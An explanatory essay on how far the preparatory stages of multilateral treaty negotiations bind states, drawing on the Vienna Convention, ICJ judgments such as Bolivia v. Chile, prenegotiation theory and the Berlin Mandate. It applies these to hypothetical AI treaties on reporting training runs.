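# How binding are preparatory stages in multilateral AI treaty negotiations?

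## The stages of treaty-making and what "binding" can mean

A multilateral treaty is a written agreement among several states that has the force of international law between them. Before negotiating the text, states usually hold informal talks, ask experts to study the problem, decide which body should take it up and often circulate drafts. A mandate is a decision that sets up such a body and defines what it may discuss, draft or negotiate, and by when. The preparatory stage is everything states do together on a future treaty before a body with an agreed mandate to negotiate it begins work.

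A state that takes part in preparing a treaty becomes bound by it only through a later formal act, its consent to be bound, which it may withhold even after years of talks. Yet by the time formal negotiation opens, states have often settled who takes part, what is on the agenda and which wording is under discussion, and a government that dislikes the result may find it awkward to leave. This now matters in practice for artificial intelligence. States agreed in 2013 to start discussing autonomous weapons, the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation of 46 states) completed a convention on AI in 2024, and early efforts towards international rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) followed in 2026.

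### From a proposal to a treaty in force

In 1977 Australia, Egypt, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands and Sri Lanka asked the UN General Assembly to review how states make multilateral treaties. The UN Secretary-General's survey for that review, *Analytical Review of the Process* (1985), covered some 200 treaties concluded within the UN in under 35 years. It found that the process varied greatly, but that a small body (a committee of government representatives, an expert group or the secretariat) almost always did the early work, and a body whose membership roughly matched the states that might join did the last part.

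Scholars divide the process in different ways. Chasek (2001), in *Earth negotiations*, found six phases and five turning points in three decades of environmental diplomacy, while Ivers describes environmental conventions in terms of issue definition, fact-finding, bargaining and later strengthening. The usual course looks like this:

| Step | Who acts | What document results | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
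| Proposal | A government, official, secretariat or outside organisation | A letter, paper or request for an agenda item | The body that controls the agenda |
| Informal talks | Interested governments | A chair's summary, or nothing | No one formally; states can stay away |
| Study | An expert or working group | A report | Any member, if the group works by consensus |
| Mandate | A parent body such as the General Assembly | A resolution or decision | A large enough vote against, or one state under consensus |
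| Drafting | A preparatory or negotiating committee | A draft treaty, often with brackets | The committee's members, under its decision rule |
| Adoption | A treaty conference or the General Assembly | The final text | A blocking minority, or one state under consensus |
| Signature and ratification | Each government, often with its parliament | A signature, then an instrument of ratification | Each state, for itself only |
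| Entry into force | The states that have ratified | A treaty in force among those states | States that stay out, if too few others ratify |

The origin of a proposal seems to matter little for what follows, but prior study matters more. At the Council of Europe, the Committee of Ministers generally decides whether to start work on a convention after a committee of experts has reported on whether one is advisable and feasible. According to the United Nations survey, organisations that make good use of such studies are less likely to begin treaties they must later abandon. In arms control, a group of governmental experts often carries out the study. The name can mislead, because the members represent states and often have no power to negotiate.

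In some organisations, the mandate clearly marks the start of treaty-making. At the International Labour Organization (ILO), a treaty starts when the Governing Body puts its subject on the agenda of the annual conference, and the procedure takes up to 30 months. The UN General Assembly often begins more tentatively and strengthens or weakens the undertaking at later sessions, as reports come in. States may even put off deciding whether they are writing a treaty, as they did when they worked on a code of conduct for the transfer of technology in the UN's trade and development body.

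Drafting may fall to a preparatory committee, which readies the agenda, rules and draft text for a later conference, or to a negotiating committee, which works out the treaty itself. Delegates put square brackets around wording they have not agreed, which records the objection but keeps the disputed words in the draft. Organisations differ on when drafting should start. The ILO's secretariat sends governments precisely worded provisions well before the conference first considers a convention. The Hague Conference on Private International Law, which prepares treaties on matters such as cross-border family and commercial disputes, normally waits until the second expert meeting to avoid narrowing the options too soon, a precaution that makes sense only if early wording tends to shape later drafts.

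A treaty conference is the meeting at which authorised delegates settle and adopt the text. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adoption requires the votes of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Many bodies instead adopt texts by consensus, meaning without formal objection. Touval (1989) points out in *Multilateral Negotiation* that support for a consensus text may vary a good deal, since nobody has to favour it as long as nobody opposes it. Consensus also gives every participant a veto. The conference that produced the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which states later took up autonomous weapons, created this veto by leaving voting out of its rules of procedure.

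A treaty text binds no state by itself, even if it was adopted unanimously. By signing, a state usually shows support and an intention to consider joining. Ratification, the formal confirmation that often follows approval by a parliament, is the usual way to consent to be bound. States adopted the 1963 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations unanimously, yet Austria told the UN around 1980 that the convention had one of the weaker ratification records. In the same published exchange, the Netherlands warned that a treaty adopted by consensus may remain "a dead letter" if states that raised no objection decline to join.

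### Where preparation ends and negotiation begins

The steps are less separate than the table suggests. Negotiation can start before an organisation formally decides to make a treaty, in which case the United Nations survey calls the decision "merely an episode in those negotiations". Canada's government described final negotiation as often closely related to the preparatory phase, or part of it.

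The UN also asked governments whether, if the General Assembly was to complete treaties itself, states should lengthen the preparatory stage so that the Assembly would receive more nearly finished texts. Most of those that addressed the point favoured mature drafts. Spain said yes in all cases, though it thought the Assembly a poor place to adopt treaties. Cuba and Qatar said it depended on the treaty. West Germany thought the Assembly could succeed only with advanced drafts, and Italy wanted texts that already had broad support. The United States, writing about treaty-making more generally, complained that conferences drafted too many important provisions, sometimes in a hurry. It asked experts to prepare complete texts, with alternatives on the points most likely to divide states.

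These were good arguments for efficiency, but following them also moves decisions to an earlier stage, when fewer states may be present. The Netherlands suggested that a conference could limit or skip its general debate because states had already had ample opportunity to comment. According to the United Nations summary of the General Assembly debates, some representatives went further and wanted adoption to be a mere "ceremony" after the negotiations were over. Something similar had already happened in environmental law. By 1980 the UN Environment Programme had sponsored seven agreements, and the conferences that adopted them made relatively few changes to the drafts they received.

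States can also settle the substance of an agreement outside the official bodies. Touval describes how the United States and the Soviet Union worked out drafts between themselves, including one for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the UN's disarmament committee then adopted. In 1975 France and the United States agreed on exchange rates before the Rambouillet summit, and their understanding became the basis of the agreement all six governments reached there.

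The Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, by contrast, opened without the prepared draft that most conferences start from, and its delegates did most of the work themselves over many sessions. Canada, which knew that conference well, saw drawbacks to both approaches. With too little preparation, a serious disagreement can stay hidden until the conference has begun. A short conference after long preparation may leave states too little time to propose changes that would mean rethinking the text. Canada also observed that once states have convened a conference, they are usually expected to produce a treaty.

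A mandate to negotiate is therefore a usable marker of when formal negotiation begins, but a poor guide to when states settle the substance. States sometimes choose to settle it earlier, as the governments in the UN review proposed. The timing can also shift without anyone deciding that it should.

### What prenegotiation theory adds

Political scientists who study bargaining call the period before formal talks "prenegotiation". Harold Saunders, a former American diplomat, divided it into defining the problem, building a commitment to negotiate and arranging the talks. An essay first published in 1989 and included in *Negotiation and Conflict Management* (Zartman 2008) gives the fullest account of the period's functions. Zartman says prenegotiation begins when at least one party considers negotiating and tells the others. It ends when the parties agree to exchange formal proposals, or when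 one of them gives up the idea.

In between, the parties learn how risky negotiation would be and what they could lose through agreement or failure. They test whether others are likely to reciprocate concessions. They gather support at home, select the participants and sometimes take provisional steps such as a ceasefire or a moratorium on weapons tests. Above all, they discard definitions of the problem that leave no room for a joint solution. According to Zartman, prenegotiation mainly eliminates options, while formal negotiation selects among those left. If so, a state that joins late may find that its preferred option has been eliminated without a vote.

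Touval applies the idea to talks among many states. Before formal negotiation can open, the participants must agree on an agenda and rules of procedure. If the talks are held outside a standing organisation, they must also agree on who attends, which can be seriously contested. Before the 1954 Geneva conference on Indochina, the United States wanted Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia to attend because it expected them to take a strong anti-Communist line. France hesitated, partly because seating them as equals meant giving the same standing to the Vietminh, the movement it was fighting.

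Researchers disagree on whether prenegotiation counts as negotiation. According to an essay in E-International Relations, Janice Gross Stein treats it as a separate process that sets broad boundaries and identifies participants. The essay objects that these tasks are hard to tell apart from negotiating. Zartman takes a middle view, in which the parties do something different from negotiating during prenegotiation but are already on the way to an agreement.

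Zartman also holds that parties lose less by leaving during prenegotiation than later, because they have not yet made any commitments, and that they can therefore state their real interests and maximum demands more freely. This is plausible, but he infers it and does not measure what parties lose by leaving at any stage. Much of the research behind the claim concerned arms control and the Middle East, where adversaries were deciding whether to talk at all. A UN working group differs in that its members meet every year whatever happens.

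Zartman also qualifies the claim. Signals about future concessions are not yet commitments, but a party that gives them and then refuses to follow through in the negotiation itself damages its reputation. On this account, a state can leave easily only until others start to rely on what it has told them. Refusing late can even win concessions. Touval notes that at the 1975 Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, Romania, Malta and Turkey withheld their consent from an otherwise finished text until the others accepted their proposals. They were holding out for better terms, though, which is easier to defend than walking away.

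### Four senses of "binding"

"Binding" can mean at least four things here, and a preparatory step may bind a state in one sense but not the others. Suppose states are preparing a treaty under which each would report any AI training run above a certain size.

In the narrowest sense, a commitment is binding if a state has a legal duty to keep it. If governments made a legally binding agreement to negotiate the reporting treaty in good faith, a state that refused to attend the talks would break the law, though it could still lawfully reject the treaty. Such agreements are the exception in preparatory work, and whether one exists depends on what the states intended and wrote.

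Procedure also limits states by fixing what a body may do and who can change that. If the mandate for the reporting treaty covered only civilian AI, a state that wanted to include military systems would first have to get the mandate widened, and under consensus a single objector could block the change. The state would then be unable to get what it wanted in that body, even though it had promised nothing.

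A draft can also bind by becoming the default text, which stands unless someone changes it. If the first draft exempted training runs by universities, states opposed to the exemption would have to persuade the others to remove it, while those in favour could wait. This effect is strongest when negotiators use a "single negotiating text", one draft that a mediator or chair revises after hearing each side's criticisms. Touval considers the technique almost essential when many parties negotiate, and observes that it assumes they accept the draft's basic framework and leaves room for marginal changes.

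Finally, withdrawing can hurt a government politically. A government that campaigned for the reporting treaty for two years and then walked out just before the conference would break no rule, but its allies and voters might trust it less. Many governments also dislike standing alone against a large group, and some drop an objection for that reason. Others do not mind. In the 1975 talks, Malta kept pressing its demands even when the other states threatened to exclude it.

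Zartman's claim that leaving early does a state little harm applies only to the political sense of "binding", not to the other three. A state that leaves the preparatory talks early may lose little reputation, but it gives up its say over the mandate and the first draft. If it later wants the treaty, it will have to work with choices that others made without it.

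## When preliminary talks create legal duties

Taking part in negotiations does not legally bind a state to their result. States may start and end negotiations as they choose, and discussing a subject does not oblige them to keep discussing it. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, made both points in *Obligation to Negotiate Access to the Pacific Ocean* (2018), when it rejected Bolivia's argument that a century of diplomatic exchanges obliged Chile to negotiate over a route to the sea. A government preparing an AI treaty can therefore usually stop without breaking the law. The exceptions depend on what its representatives have signed, written or publicly promised during the talks.

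### What each formal step commits a state to

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties attaches different legal effects to different steps in making a treaty. The International Court of Justice treats several of the convention's rules as customary law, so they also apply to states that never joined it.

Adoption under Article 9 settles the wording of a treaty. A treaty conference adopts the text by the two-thirds majority described earlier, while in other settings all the states that drew up the text must normally agree. Authentication under Article 10 then fixes one version as final, usually when delegates sign or initial it. Neither step by itself binds a state to the treaty.

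Articles 11 to 17 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties set out how a state consents to be bound by a treaty. It can do so by signing, by exchanging documents with another state, by ratifying (some treaties call this acceptance or approval), by acceding to a treaty it did not sign, or in any other way the states agree on. Where a treaty requires ratification, consent normally takes effect when the state exchanges or deposits its ratification document or notifies the other states. A state can consent to only part of a treaty if the treaty permits this or the other parties agree.

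Articles 12 and 13 matter most for early talks. Under Article 12, a signature alone, or even initials, can bind a state if the negotiators agreed that it should. Under Article 13, two governments can make a treaty by exchanging letters if they meant the exchange to have that effect. Officials can therefore conclude a treaty with a short paper that looks like a working document. A signed treaty can also fail to take effect. In 1895 Bolivia and Chile signed a treaty under which Bolivia would have received coastal territory, but they agreed that it would enter into force only if both congresses approved a further protocol. That never happened, so the treaty never took effect.

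Under Article 18, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it is obliged only to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join. The same duty applies to a state that has ratified a treaty not yet in force, unless entry into force takes unduly long. A state that had signed the training-run reporting treaty imagined earlier probably could not order its developers to destroy the records of those runs, but a state still preparing the treaty could.

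In 1966 the International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that drafted the convention, proposed that this duty begin earlier, when states agreed to enter into negotiations, and last as long as the negotiations did. Governments deleted that part at the Vienna conference. If states would not accept such a duty during formal negotiations, it is hard to argue that one exists in the preparatory stage before them.

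Two other articles give a text some effect before it enters into force. Under Article 24(4), the clauses on how states join, when the treaty starts, what reservations they may make and what the depositary does apply from adoption, since states could not ratify the treaty without them. The depositary is the office that keeps the treaty documents. Under Article 25, states can agree to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally, as they did for decades with the GATT trade agreement. A state can normally end provisional application for itself by telling the others that it does not intend to join.

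Early talks can also affect how a treaty is interpreted long after it enters into force. Article 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows an interpreter to consult the preparatory work to confirm what a clause means, or to settle its meaning if the text is ambiguous or obscure, or leads to an absurd result. Delegates therefore have a reason to put objections on record even when they cannot change the draft. The convention does not define preparatory work, so lawyers can dispute whether a chair's summary of an informal meeting counts.

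### Promises to negotiate

States can oblige themselves to negotiate, and they must then do so in good faith. The ICJ said in the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases (1969), about how West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands should divide the seabed, that such negotiations must be meaningful. They are not meaningful if one side insists on its own position without considering any change to it. In a 2011 judgment, the Court added that each side should show reasonable regard for the other's interests. That case concerned the 1995 Interim Accord, in which Greece and the country now called North Macedonia had agreed to keep negotiating over the country's name. Greece alleged that its neighbour had negotiated in bad faith, but the Court found that Greece had not proved it.

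Bolivia's lawyers argued in 2018 that a state with a duty to negotiate must at least receive the other side's proposals, consider them, attend meetings about them and look for ways around obstacles. The Court did not rule on that argument. Even under this standard, a state can attend every meeting, reject every proposal for a stated reason and still comply. An agreement to negotiate normally includes no promise to reach an agreement, and courts do not presume bad faith.

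A few promises go further. In Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states undertake to pursue negotiations in good faith on nuclear disarmament. The ICJ held in a 1996 advisory opinion that this is a duty to achieve a precise result, which means that the parties must conclude the negotiations as well as pursue them. Daudet, in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge ad hoc Daudet*, asks whether talks with a fixed result still count as negotiation, since freedom to end without agreement is part of what the word means. (Yves Daudet sat in the 2018 case as Bolivia's choice of judge, because no Bolivian was on the bench.)

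The duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament under Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been hard to enforce. When the Marshall Islands sued India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom over disarmament, the International Court of Justice dismissed the cases in 2016 without deciding whether any of them had broken a duty. Article VI is also part of a treaty that states had already ratified, so a preparatory body is unlikely to create a similar duty by itself.

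### When the record of a meeting is a treaty

The more realistic danger for diplomats is that a paper they regard as a record of talks turns out to be a binding agreement. In December 1990, the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia signed the minutes of a meeting in Doha about a territorial dispute between Qatar and Bahrain. The minutes allowed a few more months for Saudi mediation, after which the parties could take the dispute to the ICJ. Bahrain's minister later said he had never intended to make a binding agreement. The ICJ held in 1994 that the minutes were binding regardless, because they listed commitments the governments had accepted and did not merely summarise a discussion.

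The prime ministers of Greece and Turkey had also mentioned the Court in a joint communiqué from their 1975 meeting in Brussels, writing that it should resolve their dispute over the continental shelf of the Aegean Sea. Greece brought the case alone the following year. The judges accepted that a communiqué can be an international agreement, depending on the kind of act or transaction it expresses. The case ended after they examined the talks before and after the meeting and found that the two leaders had not committed themselves to let either side sue without the other.

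Senior politicians were involved both times, and both texts concerned taking a dispute to the same court. But the Doha minutes set out a procedure and the date from which the parties could use it, while the communiqué left the two governments to work out how to submit the case.

A document's formal title does not settle whether it is binding either. In a case between Gabon and Equatorial Guinea, Gabon relied on the "Bata Convention", which purported to fix their border. The ICJ (2025) found by 14 votes to one that it was not a treaty with the force of law. Some of its terms suggested that the two states might have meant to be bound, but they had never put it into effect and had continued to negotiate about the border for decades. The court took this as a strong indication that they had not thought they were making a treaty. Continued talks can thus count as evidence that an earlier document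 was not legally binding.

### Public promises by one state

A state can also bind itself without any agreement. In 1974 the French president and his ministers said publicly that France would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere after that year's tests. Australia and New Zealand, which were suing France, did not regard the statements as a sufficient guarantee. The ICJ held in the *Nuclear Tests* cases that the statements legally bound France. A public statement has this effect if the state intends to be bound by it, even if nobody offers anything in return and no negotiation is under way.

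*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Salam* cites an older case in which a foreign minister's assurance was enough to create a legal duty. Norway's minister, Ihlen, had told Denmark that his government would not make difficulties over Greenland, and in 1933 the ICJ's predecessor held that Norway could therefore no longer contest Danish sovereignty there.

Few of the statements delegates make in preparatory talks meet this standard. Judges look at the content of a statement and the circumstances in which an official made it. A delegate who says their government is willing to discuss limits on AI training is describing a policy, which the government may change. An announcement that the government will not permit a certain kind of training is closer to what France did.

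### Bolivia v. Chile

The 2018 judgment is a test of whether talks can become binding gradually. Bolivia had more than 400 kilometres of coast when it became independent. Chile occupied that coast in a war that began in 1879, and in a 1904 peace treaty Bolivia recognised it as Chilean "absolutely and in perpetuity". Over the next century the two governments repeatedly discussed giving Bolivia its own outlet to the sea. In 2013 Bolivia asked the ICJ to declare that Chile had a duty to negotiate one.

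The Court looked for an intention to be legally bound. The words the parties used, the subject and the conditions of the talks must show that intention. If the parties have not stated it expressly, judges may infer it from an objective examination of all the evidence. The ICJ went through the documents in order and found no such intention in any of them:

| Document | What the governments wrote | Why it created no duty to negotiate |
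|---|---|---|
| Minutes, 1920 | Chile was willing to seek a port for Bolivia and accepted new negotiations, subject to a plebiscite on the territory | They listed no commitments, and Bolivia's own minister had said that the declarations created no rights or obligations |
| Memorandum, 1926 | Chile had not rejected the idea of giving Bolivia a strip of land and a port | Chile had addressed it to the United States and accepted no duty in it |
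| Exchange of notes, 1950 | Bolivia proposed formal, direct negotiations; Chile replied that it was open to them | The notes differed in wording and position, and Chile expressed only willingness |
| Memorandum, 1961 | Chile's ambassador repeated the 1950 position | Repeating it added no obligation |
| Charaña declaration, 1975 | The two presidents resolved to continue their dialogue on vital issues, including Bolivia's landlocked situation | The language was political and did not mention sovereign access to the sea |
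| Communiqués, 1986 | The foreign ministers announced further talks | The texts were separate and differently worded, and neither mentioned sovereign access |
| Declaration of 2000 and agenda of 2006 | The governments would discuss all essential issues, later including "the maritime issue" | Willingness to talk, or a topic on an agenda, is not a duty to negotiate |

After the Charaña declaration, Chile offered Bolivia a coastline and a corridor of land north of the city of Arica in exchange for an equal area of Bolivian territory. A 1929 protocol required Chile to get Peru's agreement. Peru instead proposed that the three countries share sovereignty over part of the area, and Bolivia and Chile both refused. The Court called these negotiations meaningful but still found no duty to continue them. Likewise, even if preparatory talks on an AI treaty settled nearly every article, that progress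 alone would not oblige the participants to finish negotiating.

Bolivia also argued that Chile had accepted a duty to negotiate by staying silent. The Court answered that silence counts only when the other state's conduct calls for a response, and Bolivia had identified no statement that did. Bolivia also relied on estoppel, which stops a state from going back on a clear statement that another state has relied on to its own detriment or to the first state's advantage. Chile had repeatedly said that it was willing to negotiate, but not that it had to, and Bolivia could not show that it had changed its position to its detriment. A state that passed costly AI legislation because another had clearly promised to negotiate would have a better case.

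The judges also rejected Bolivia's claim based on "legitimate expectations." Tribunals use that idea in disputes between foreign investors and governments, but the Court found no general rule of international law behind it. The UN Charter did not support Bolivia's claim either, because it requires states to settle disputes peacefully but lets them choose the method.

The judgment's treatment of resolutions may be its most useful part for multilateral negotiations. Between 1979 and 1989, the General Assembly of the Organization of American States adopted 11 resolutions on the dispute, several of them urging the two countries to negotiate. Chile never voted for any of them, but three times it did not oppose a consensus. The Court held that the resolutions were recommendations and that joining a consensus did not legally bind Chile to their content. By the same reasoning, a state does not commit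 itself to negotiate by letting a UN resolution on AI negotiations pass without a vote.

### Can many non-binding steps add up to a duty?

Bolivia's last argument was that the whole history might create a duty even if no single document did. Chile replied that acts without legal force have none when combined, which one of its lawyers summed up as "0 + 0 + 0 = 0". The Court agreed with Chile. It found that Bolivia had assumed a duty could arise without a specific legal basis, and that since each proposed basis had failed, considering them together changed nothing. The Court did not need to decide whether the exchanges formed a continuous process. It ruled by 12 votes to three that Chile had undertaken no legal obligation to negotiate, and added that the two countries remained free to keep talking.

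This is the closest thing in law to a test of drift. Drift here means preparatory work that settles a treaty's substance, or takes the treaty's place, without anyone having decided that it should. Under the majority's reasoning, drift creates no legal duty. A state must have accepted an obligation at some point in the process, in a text or statement that a court can cite.

In its 2025 border judgment, the ICJ accepted that several indications pointing in the same direction can be more decisive than any one of them. Despite their apparent conflict, the two rulings are compatible if one distinguishes evidence of an obligation from the obligation itself. Several weak indications may together prove that states meant a particular document to bind them, but the number of documents makes no difference if states meant none of them to be binding.

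Daudet thought the majority too rigid. In his view, the minutes of 1920, the notes of 1950 and the talks of 1975 to 1978 each created a duty to negotiate, so he could find for Bolivia without relying on the argument that they created one cumulatively. He read the Bolivian minister's 1920 disclaimer as covering only the terms of a future transfer, not the promise to discuss one, because it would have made no sense for Bolivia to disclaim what it wanted.

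He also defended the accumulation argument. He wrote that international law is not arithmetic and sometimes gives weight to repetition, as it does with a state's protests. He thought that the line between intention and obligation may blur when senior officials repeat an intention for years, and that the Court should at least have asked whether it had. He doubted that the law should protect Chile's conduct if it had spent a century making political promises while carefully avoiding legal ones.

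Salam reached the same result for different reasons. He would require less evidence to prove a duty to negotiate because it demands little of a state, which keeps the right to disagree. He thought the 1950 notes were enough and that later conduct confirmed them. He put particular weight on a 1978 letter in which Chile's president, Augusto Pinochet, told his Bolivian counterpart about "negotiations that we are committed to".

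Salam's argument is attractive where the duty is light, but the duty Bolivia described in its written pleadings was heavy. It would have lasted until Bolivia had its access to the sea, and Bolivia's lawyers said only later that they merely wanted Chile to resume negotiations. Daudet himself recognised why the majority was cautious, since a looser rule could leave a state with a duty it did not foresee. Such a rule would also give governments a reason to say less in early talks, when, on Zartman's account of prenegotiation, they most need to explore options freely. The majority's rule also has a drawback, because it lets a government raise another's hopes for decades without owing it any legal duty.

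### The International Law Commission's draft conclusions

Governments now make many agreements that they do not want to be legally binding, under names such as memorandum of understanding or joint declaration. In 2023 the International Law Commission began work on how to distinguish these from treaties. Mathias Forteau, who had been one of Bolivia's lawyers in the case against Chile, leads the drafting. At the Commission's 2026 session, its members provisionally adopted five draft conclusions. Fife (2026), who chaired the drafting committee, presented them in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*. The conclusions are nonbinding guidance for governments.

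Under the main test, which the ICJ applied to Bolivia and Chile, an agreement is binding only if the participants share an intention to be legally bound. If they have not stated their intention, one has to infer it case by case from a set of elements taken as a whole. The Commission plans to draft the list of elements at its next session.

A statement in a text that it is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to show what the participants intended. Forteau first proposed "sufficient", but the drafters weakened it because other clauses, such as one on dispute settlement, can contradict the disclaimer. Some members wanted a presumption that a text with such a disclaimer does not bind, and others opposed it. The absence of a disclaimer does not by itself make a text binding.

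The draft conclusions define a non-legally binding agreement as a written agreement that, "as such", creates no rights or obligations and has no other binding effects under international law. The words "as such" mean that the agreement has no binding force of its own but may still matter through another rule. For example, the International Law Commission (2014) had already accepted that the parties' agreement on how to interpret a treaty must be taken into account even if it is not legally binding. If states preparing an AI treaty agreed on a non-binding definition of "frontier model", the definition would not oblige anyone to regulate anything. But if the finished treaty used the same term without defining it, an interpreter could consult the definition as preparatory work under Article 32.

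The further legal effects of non-binding agreements are still in dispute. Santalova reports in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* that members of the International Law Commission mentioned the use of such agreements in interpretation, in the formation of customary law and as a step towards a treaty. They were more cautious about whether a non-binding agreement could give rise to estoppel or to duties of good faith. Oyarzabal (2024), speaking as a member of the Commission, had earlier warned it against creating a regime for non-binding agreements that mirrors the law of treaties. If these agreements lost the flexibility that makes them useful, governments might stop writing them down.

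Texts that mix binding and non-binding provisions are a further difficulty. Santalova reports that members cited two codes of conduct on maritime security whose signatories declared them non-binding except for one provision. Forteau had written that a binding provision makes the whole agreement a treaty, but after hearing these examples he said he would deal with such exceptions in the commentary.

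The draft also covers agreements between ministries, agencies and territorial units, so a memorandum between two national AI safety institutes could fall within it. The International Law Commission adopted its session report on 30 July 2026, and governments began debating it on 26 October, according to the UN Sixth Committee's *Report of the International Law Commission*. Governments can still press for changes.

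### A checklist for a joint statement on AI

Suppose the technology ministers of six countries sign a two-page "Joint Statement on Frontier AI". They write that they "are ready to open negotiations next year" on a treaty on reporting training runs, and that until then they "will share" reports of serious AI incidents within 72 hours. One paragraph provides that the statement creates no legal obligations. Another refers disagreements about incident reports to an arbitrator for a final decision. At the press conference, one minister promises that her country will not license any training run above a stated size until the treaty is in force.

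| Question to ask | Answer for this statement |
|---|---|
| Could the people who made it commit their states? | Uncertain. Heads of government and foreign ministers can do so by virtue of their office, but a technology minister may need specific authority. |
| Did they accept commitments or express willingness? | Both. Being "ready to open negotiations" resembles Chile's reply of 1950, while the 72-hour rule is a specific commitment. |
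| Did they state whether the text is binding? | Yes. They wrote that it creates no legal obligations, which is normally sufficient. |
| Does any other clause contradict that? | Yes. Final decisions by an arbitrator make little sense if there are no obligations to rule on. |
| How did the states behave afterwards? | Not yet known. Asking parliaments to approve the statement would suggest a treaty; years of further talks on the same points would suggest the opposite. |
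| Did one state make a promise of its own? | Yes. The licensing pledge is public and specific, so it may bind that country if the minister had authority and meant it as a legal undertaking. |
| Has another state relied on a clear promise to its cost? | Not so far. If one halts its own training runs because of the licensing pledge, it may have an argument based on estoppel. |

On these facts, none of the six countries has to open negotiations. A lawyer could argue that they must share incident reports, but the ministers could remove most of that risk by deleting the arbitration clause. They could also avoid calling the text an "agreement", as a speaker on a Council of Europe panel advised for non-binding instruments. The licensing pledge needs separate attention because the joint statement's disclaimer does not obviously cover what a minister says at a press conference.

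If the ministers wanted a duty to negotiate, they would have to change the text. With proper authority, they could write that their states "undertake to open negotiations by 1 June" and remove the disclaimer. The six countries would then probably have a binding agreement to negotiate. Each would have to attend the talks, consider the others' proposals and be prepared to modify its own position, but could still refuse the treaty at the end.

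## How mandates and rules of procedure limit the later negotiation

A mandate limited to civilian AI can prevent negotiators from setting rules for military systems. The rules of procedure, which determine how states adopt a text, can limit the outcome just as much.

A treaty conference is not legally bound to follow its preparatory committee's advice on procedure. In the United Nations review of treaty-making, Austria called a conference the master of its own procedure, in practice as well as in law. But if a conference adopts its rules by consensus, any state can hold up the work until it gets the rule it wants.

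### A worked example

Suppose three states are negotiating the training-run reporting treaty, and a single number measures how strict a text is. Zero means no treaty, and higher numbers mean developers must report smaller runs in more detail. State A prefers a strictness of 2, B prefers 4 and C prefers 9. If the talks fail, each state gets 0, so each accepts any text that is at least as close to its preferred number as 0 is.

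| State | Preferred strictness | Texts it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 to 4 |
| B | 4 | 0 to 8 |
| C | 9 | 0 to 18 |

Under consensus, all three states must accept the text, so it can be no stricter than 4. If two of the three are enough, B and C can adopt a text as strict as 8 without A, even though no state's preferences have changed.

The voting rule limits the possible results, but the outcome also depends on who makes the proposal. If C makes the only proposal, it can get 4 under consensus and 8 by vote. If B makes it, the result is 4 under either rule, because B wants 4. A mandate narrows the range of possible results. If the states agreed beforehand to go no higher than 3, C could get only 3 under either rule. If they agreed to go no lower than 5, consensus would produce no treaty, while a vote could still produce a text between 5 and 8.

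This reasoning comes from Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), which developed an agenda-setting model to explain public spending. In the model, one body proposes a budget, voters can only accept or reject it, and a known fallback budget applies if they reject it. The worse the fallback is for voters, the more the proposer can get them to accept.

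The model assumes that all preferences lie along one line and that each participant prefers texts closer to its own ideal. The example also assumes that a text that is too strict is as bad as one that is too lax by the same amount. The proposer knows what the others will accept and makes one offer that nobody can amend. The others compare that offer only with the fallback, which everyone knows. Treaty talks meet these conditions only in part, because delegates trade one issue against another, conceal their real limits and propose amendments. The model also assumes that the result applies to everyone, but State A can lose the vote on a text of 8 and then not ratify it, which leaves B and C with a stricter treaty that has fewer members.

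The fallback can also change. Suppose B and C can take a text of 8 to another body and adopt it there by vote if consensus fails. A must now compare any proposal with 8 instead of 0, and it gains nothing by blocking. The negotiators of the Arms Trade Treaty eventually created such a fallback.

### The Berlin Mandate

Under the 1992 UN climate convention, industrialised countries were to aim to return their greenhouse gas emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. At their first conference, in Berlin in 1995, the parties agreed that this was inadequate and opened talks on a stronger instrument, a decision that became known as the Berlin Mandate. According to India Environment Portal's *A mandate for the future* (1996), governments agreed to finish by the third conference in 1997, to consider a proposal from small island states that industrialised countries cut emissions by 20 per cent by 2005, and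 to introduce no new commitments for developing countries.

Developing countries had refused to accept binding limits. According to India Water Portal's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change COP-1*, they argued that developed countries bore historical responsibility for climate change. They also had less money for emission cuts and gave priority to development and ending poverty. The United States joined the consensus in Berlin and so accepted their exclusion from such limits, which it later tried to undo.

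Some members of Congress were uneasy about the mandate while the talks were still in the analysis stage. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change* records that they wanted to know what the United States might be agreeing to, and whether different duties for rich and poor countries would put it at an economic disadvantage. In January 1997 the US government proposed that all parties, including developing countries, adopt binding emission obligations by 2005. Developing countries answered that the mandate ruled this out.

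On 25 July 1997, the U.S. Senate voted 95 to 0 for *S. Res. 98* (1997), a resolution by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. It stated that the United States should not sign any new climate agreement that would seriously harm its economy. It also opposed new limits for industrialised countries unless developing countries took on new, scheduled commitments within the same compliance period. The first condition left room for argument, but the second required commitments that the Berlin Mandate had excluded.

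The resolution expressed the Senate's opinion and had no legal force, but it mattered a great deal politically because the president needs two thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. It also came late, when delegates were about to meet in Bonn with a full negotiating text for the first time, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 105-54* (1997). *Watching Government* (Crow, 1997) reported that month that the administration was still planning binding caps for industrialised countries and an exemption for developing ones.

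Byrd hoped the vote would give American negotiators the clout to complete a truly global treaty, according to a newsletter from the Competitive Enterprise Institute (1997), a free-market advocacy group. Negotiators who can point to a parliament that refuses to compromise sometimes win concessions, if the other side would rather concede than see the talks fail. Here the developing countries had little to fear from failure, because it would also have left them without new commitments. They could cite a decision the United States had accepted two years earlier.

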